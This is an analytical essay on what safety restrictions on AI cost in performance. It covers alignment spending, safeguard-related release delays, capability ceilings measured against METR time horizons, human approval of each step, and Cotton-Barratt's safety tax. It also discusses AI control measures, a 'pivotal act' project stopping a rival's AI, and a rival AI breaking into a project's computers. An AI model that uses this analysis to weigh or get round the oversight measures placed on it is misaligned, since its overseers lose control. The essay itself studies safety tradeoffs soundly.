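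Leike thought most of the cost of aligning a model did not depend on its size. OpenAI would have needed much the same code, labellers and research to align a model ten times larger or smaller. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a model and $10 million aligning it. If the next model costs $1 billion to develop and the same alignment work is enough, alignment adds 1% to the development cost instead of 10%. But Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning larger models, because the stakes would justify a bigger team.

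Leike did not expect the savings to last. The method depends on people judging which of two answers is better, and models will eventually do tasks that people struggle to judge. If the method can no longer align those models, making it faster won't help. Leike expected developers to need other AI systems to help with the judging, and the tools for doing this well were still under development.

InstructGPT is also a poor example of restriction, since OpenAI was trying to make the model more useful. O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a better example. It needed very little compute, but the researchers' time may have been the larger expense.

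### Release dates in 2026

Anthropic's releases provide a weak check on these estimates. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that the company gave selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months later, on June 9. According to Axios, the company at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough for wider access.

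If safeguards caused the whole two-month gap and the model had taken a year to develop, the safeguards added about 17% to its development time, but both assumptions are doubtful. Some of the two months probably went into improving the model, since Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models and Anthropic offered Preview's users an upgrade to Mythos 5 on the day it launched Fable 5. Anthropic may also have needed time to prepare for millions of customers, even without safeguards. On the other hand, it may have started on the safeguards well before April, in which case the gap could understate the work.

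The biology safeguards are more informative because Anthropic estimated how much time it saved by making them so broad at launch. It said that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by "weeks or months". The earlier release meant that biologists had to use a weaker model.

Anthropic released the narrower safeguards on August 7, 59 days after the launch, following several weeks of work. Two months is therefore a reasonable guess at how long customers would have waited for that version. The guess could be too high, since the government's suspension of Fable 5 in the same period may have distracted the staff, or too low, since Anthropic may have learned from real users' complaints. Professional biologists, whom the August version barely helped, would have waited longer.

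Axios reports that in September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on the same day it gave Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. This is consistent with Anthropic being able to reuse most of its safeguards, as OpenAI reused its alignment code. But safeguard work could still have delayed both versions.

These dates all concern access to a finished model. Anthropic's staff could presumably use Fable 5's abilities before the public safeguards were ready. A project preparing a pivotal act would have no public users who might misuse its model, so it could skip this kind of delay. Its delays would come earlier, while it was still trying to build a restricted system that worked.

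## Does the cost stay fixed or grow as general systems improve?

A restricted system that performs well when its developer finishes it may look weak two years later, because other developers have kept improving theirs. Whether the performance loss grows depends on what the restriction limits and how the developer measures the loss. A system limited to a fixed level of capability falls further behind as others improve, but improvements at other jobs don't add to the loss for a system that already does its only job well enough.

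### A fixed ceiling

Time horizons make the effect of a ceiling easy to calculate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If the doubling continues for t months:

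frontier horizon = 27 hours × 2^(t / 3.6)

The frontier's horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, so it grows about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. The table compares an unrestricted frontier system with one whose horizon is held at 27 hours and one with a constant twofold compute slowdown.

| System | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
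| Fixed ceiling | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Constant slowdown of 2 | 18 hours | 180 hours | 1,800 hours |

After two years, the unrestricted system would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 16 months of full-time work (about 167 hours a month), while the capped system would still reach that rate only on tasks that take a few days.

The same ceiling looks less limiting by other measures. Each year, the capped system falls another year behind the frontier and, if the frontier keeps its recent pace, another 14 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index. If it scores 70% on a benchmark, the gap can never exceed 30 percentage points, because the maximum score is 100%. After two years, its developer could accurately describe it as limited to tasks a hundredth as long as those frontier systems can handle, two years out of date, 28 index points behind, or at most 30 percentage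 points worse on that benchmark.

### A constant compute slowdown

A developer whose training wastes half its compute, a slowdown of 2, keeps improving but stays about two months behind at the central growth rate used earlier. At that rate, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year and time horizons grow tenfold, so each doubling of effective compute makes the horizon about 1.5 times as long. The slowed system's horizon therefore stays at two-thirds of the unrestricted system's, but the gap in hours grows tenfold each year, from 9 to 90 to 900.

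For many users the ratio is the better guide. But the hours matter more for a project whose only task takes 2,000 hours, because after two years only the unrestricted system, rather than the slowed one, would succeed at that task more often than not.

The slowdown may change over time. thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A restriction that wasted pretraining compute would probably have slowed OpenAI only a little in 2024 and would slow it more now.

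A restriction can also slow the developer's own research, and then even the ratio grows. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in research.

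If a developer barred its AI from AI research and its time horizons then doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would trail an unrestricted developer by a factor of three after one year and ten after two. Halving the pace is pessimistic, since METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. But a project that follows the minimality principle would probably be slowed somewhat, because Yudkowsky counts AI design among the most dangerous things for an AI to think about.

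### Human approval of each step

An hour of human review adds 10% to the time for a step that takes the AI ten hours, 100% for one that takes an hour and 1,000% for one that takes six minutes. If the AI became ten times faster each year and the review still took an hour, review would grow from about 9% of the total time for the ten-hour step to more than 90% in two years.

AI is already fast enough for review time to matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI that worked five times as fast as a person would finish a ten-hour task in two hours, so an hour of review would add 50% to the total time.

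Longer tasks have the opposite effect. If people approve only finished tasks, and those grow from two hours of AI work to twenty, an hour of review goes from adding 50% to the time to adding 5%. But the reviewer has ten times as much work to judge, and if review time grows in proportion, it still adds 50%. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) argues that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

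Another AI could review the work much faster if it were good enough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Judging a plan that no automatic test can check is probably closer to that task than to writing code. So for now, AI work is likely to speed up more than its review, and the performance cost of requiring approval is likely to rise.

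How much the performance cost rises depends on how often the AI has to stop for approval. In Yudkowsky's design, only searches across all domains need the programmers' permission, and those should be rare. If one step in a hundred needs an hour's approval and each step takes the AI six minutes, review adds only 10% to the total time.

### One task that does not change

Designing a bridge doesn't get harder when other companies build better AI. If a restricted model can already do the job, its owner loses nothing on that job, no matter how much general systems improve.

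The loss can grow for a while on tasks near the limit of what the system can do, because a system with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time at 27-hour tasks. Suppose each model's horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%. On METR's standard curve, the unrestricted system's success rate on a 27-hour task would then rise from 50% to 88% after one year and 98% after two. The capped system would trail by 38 percentage points and then 48, but the gap could never exceed 50. On a one-hour task, the capped system already succeeds about 94% of the time, so the gap could never exceed about 6 points.

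Neither system has much chance today at a task far beyond the ceiling, such as one that takes 2,700 hours, so the ceiling makes almost no difference. Two years later, the unrestricted system would succeed half the time, and the capped one still only about 2% of the time.

All this assumes that the task stays the same. A model that guards a bank's network has to cope with whatever attackers use, and attackers can switch to newer models. It needs more capability as frontier models improve, so a limit that was adequate last year may now be too low.

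A pivotal act could be a task that stays equally hard as rivals improve, or one that gets harder. A device for scanning human brains does not get harder to build, although the project would have less time left to use it. Stopping a rival's AI directly would probably get harder as that AI became more capable, so a project that chose this kind of act could not safely treat the limit on its own AI's capability as fixed.

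### Safety spending at higher levels of ability

A developer who decides to raise a ceiling needs to know how much more safety work the abler system will require. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes this with a safety tax function. For each level of capability, the function gives the spending on safety that would keep the risk acceptable, as a share of the spending on capability:

safety tax = required safety spending / capability spending

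Some problems have a solution that keeps working. Builders who learn to make fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings than they first planned. Other problems, such as computer security, need more work each time the technology advances. Many need one large discovery and then a little ongoing work.

Suppose developers spend $1 billion on one generation of AI, $10 billion on the next and $100 billion on the one after. If a single $500 million safety solution works for all three, the tax falls from 50% of development spending to 5% and then 0.5%. If required safety spending starts at $50 million and grows twentyfold with each generation, the tax rises from 5% to 10% and then 20%.

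Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology usually to rise, peak and then fall to a steady level. The technology needs little protection while it is weak, and efficient safety methods are available once it is mature. In between, people have to rely on clumsy methods while they discover the efficient ones. Whether developers will accept the tax depends mostly on how high it peaks. They could easily agree to a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if safety took a thousand times as many resources as capability. A sudden rise is also harder to handle than a gradual one, because almost all new work might have to go into safety for a time.

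Cotton-Barratt tentatively places the peak in demand for AI safety work at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as able as people would struggle to build an independent power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier systems may have worked out most of the theory of how to build minds that think safely. Capping capability below the peak would spare a developer the most demanding safety work. But Yudkowsky expects a pivotal act to need an AI that can do things its builders could not work out themselves. If so, even a system with only the capability needed for that act might be close to the peak.

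Automated research can move the whole curve. The required tax rises if AI speeds up work on capability more than work on safety, and falls if the reverse happens. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research will probably benefit first because its results are easier to score. The evidence so far supports this view. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Designing new tests of AI systems is safety work, and when METR asked models to do it, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The newest models are improving at it, though, and METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

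Actual spending isn't enough to tell whether the required tax has gone up. OpenAI's researchers documented 77% more workweeks of safety and alignment work in September 2026 than in January, as the company hired people and moved others into that work. If its spending on capability grew faster, safety's share still fell. The increase may also reflect work that OpenAI should have done earlier, since much of it followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

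### Which restrictions are getting cheaper?

Data filtering removes knowledge of a field more thoroughly from larger models, but the harm it does to neighbouring fields has no clear downward trend. Anthropic's classifiers interrupt less harmless work than they did in June, partly because Anthropic now allows more requests. Neither improvement shows that the cost of restriction is falling steadily.

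Other evidence suggests that some restrictions reduce performance more as general systems improve. Opus 5 became far better at hacking than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had trained neither on hacking tasks. To keep Opus 5's hacking at Opus 4.8's level, Anthropic would probably have had to give up some of the general improvement in reading code and planning. Developers have to give up more performance to suppress skills that depend more on general ability.

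Narrow systems face a similar problem, because newer general models have overtaken some specialist models in programming and biology. A developer can rebuild a specialist model on a newer general model, as NVIDIA did, but then has to keep rebuilding it.

These trends are compatible if facts are easier to separate out than general skills. As models grow, removing facts about viruses may get easier while suppressing planning or hacking gets harder. Suppressing such skills matters more for the minimality principle.

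In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that alignment training, which taught models to be helpful and harmless, lowered small models' scores on ordinary tests but did not lower larger models' scores, and sometimes raised them. That training was meant to make the models more useful, so the results are weak evidence of what it costs to make models less capable.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews how safety properties change with model size and finds that some improve, some get worse and many stay flat or give mixed results. Larger models tend to be better calibrated, for example, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. The review also cites an argument for "safety-capability parity", which holds that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If that is correct, a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as its model would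 have to grow with the model, and its share of the compute would not shrink.

### Can the current growth rate continue?

The hundredfold gap for a fixed ceiling depends on a doubling time that has already changed. In METR's original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. The choice makes a large difference to how far a capped system falls behind:

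| Doubling time | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold |

In 2025, METR's long-run trend had models reaching a horizon of one working month in 2030, but starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach it around September 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' compute. METR's November estimate does not yet show a slowdown.

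The trend holds up well when the statistical method changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even an error of that size would change a hundredfold gap to anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. The horizons themselves were less reliable, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would affect restricted and unrestricted systems alike, so it would mostly cancel out in a comparison between them.

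Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not always take the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Nobody knows whether that continues for tasks that take months.

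It isn't clear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none, and we can't tell which from METR's tasks. There is also a good argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. If so, growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. In one forecasting model, changing the assumptions about that speed-up moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

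The cause of the recent acceleration also matters. If AI research assistants produced it, better assistants could speed up progress further, but if developers just spent more, progress would slow when their money ran short. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

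Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year but also wants far more concrete evidence. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

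Records of real work suggest slower growth than the benchmarks do. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon became about 2.6 times as long, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have made it almost four times as long. This estimate is rough because each month's curve is fitted to only two points. At the slower rate, a general system's horizon would be about five times as long as a capped system's after one year and 27 times as long after two.

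Growth looks slower still if the work has to be reliable. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that on the benchmark trend, those tasks would be 33 times as long. The length of task they can complete at that success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. A customer who needs reliable work may therefore lose less to a capability ceiling than the headline figures suggest, because the unrestricted system is improving more slowly at reliable work.

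### What a longer horizon is worth

A system with a horizon ten times as long is not necessarily worth ten times as much. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's chance of completing it. METR's note reports this result, which its author can't explain.

Much valuable work also consists of many short jobs. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people or copies of an AI could do them at once. Suppose the bridge company spends 90% of its budget on jobs that take a day or less and 10% on a design that takes months. A model capped at 27 hours can still do many of the short jobs, and the company can run as many copies as it can afford. The unrestricted model's much longer horizon would mainly help with the design.

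The kind of work matters as much as its length. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. So a developer could have a large lead in one kind of work and almost none in another.

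METR points out that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double the share of work it can take over, and that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. A firm that still needs a person to check every result may save little when its AI can attempt longer tasks.

The strategic importance of a capability gap can be out of proportion to its size. If a project has already completed its pivotal act and rivals can no longer cause a catastrophe, a rival AI with a horizon a hundred times longer does the project no harm. Before then, a much smaller lead could be decisive if it let the rival break into the project's computers or build a better AI first.
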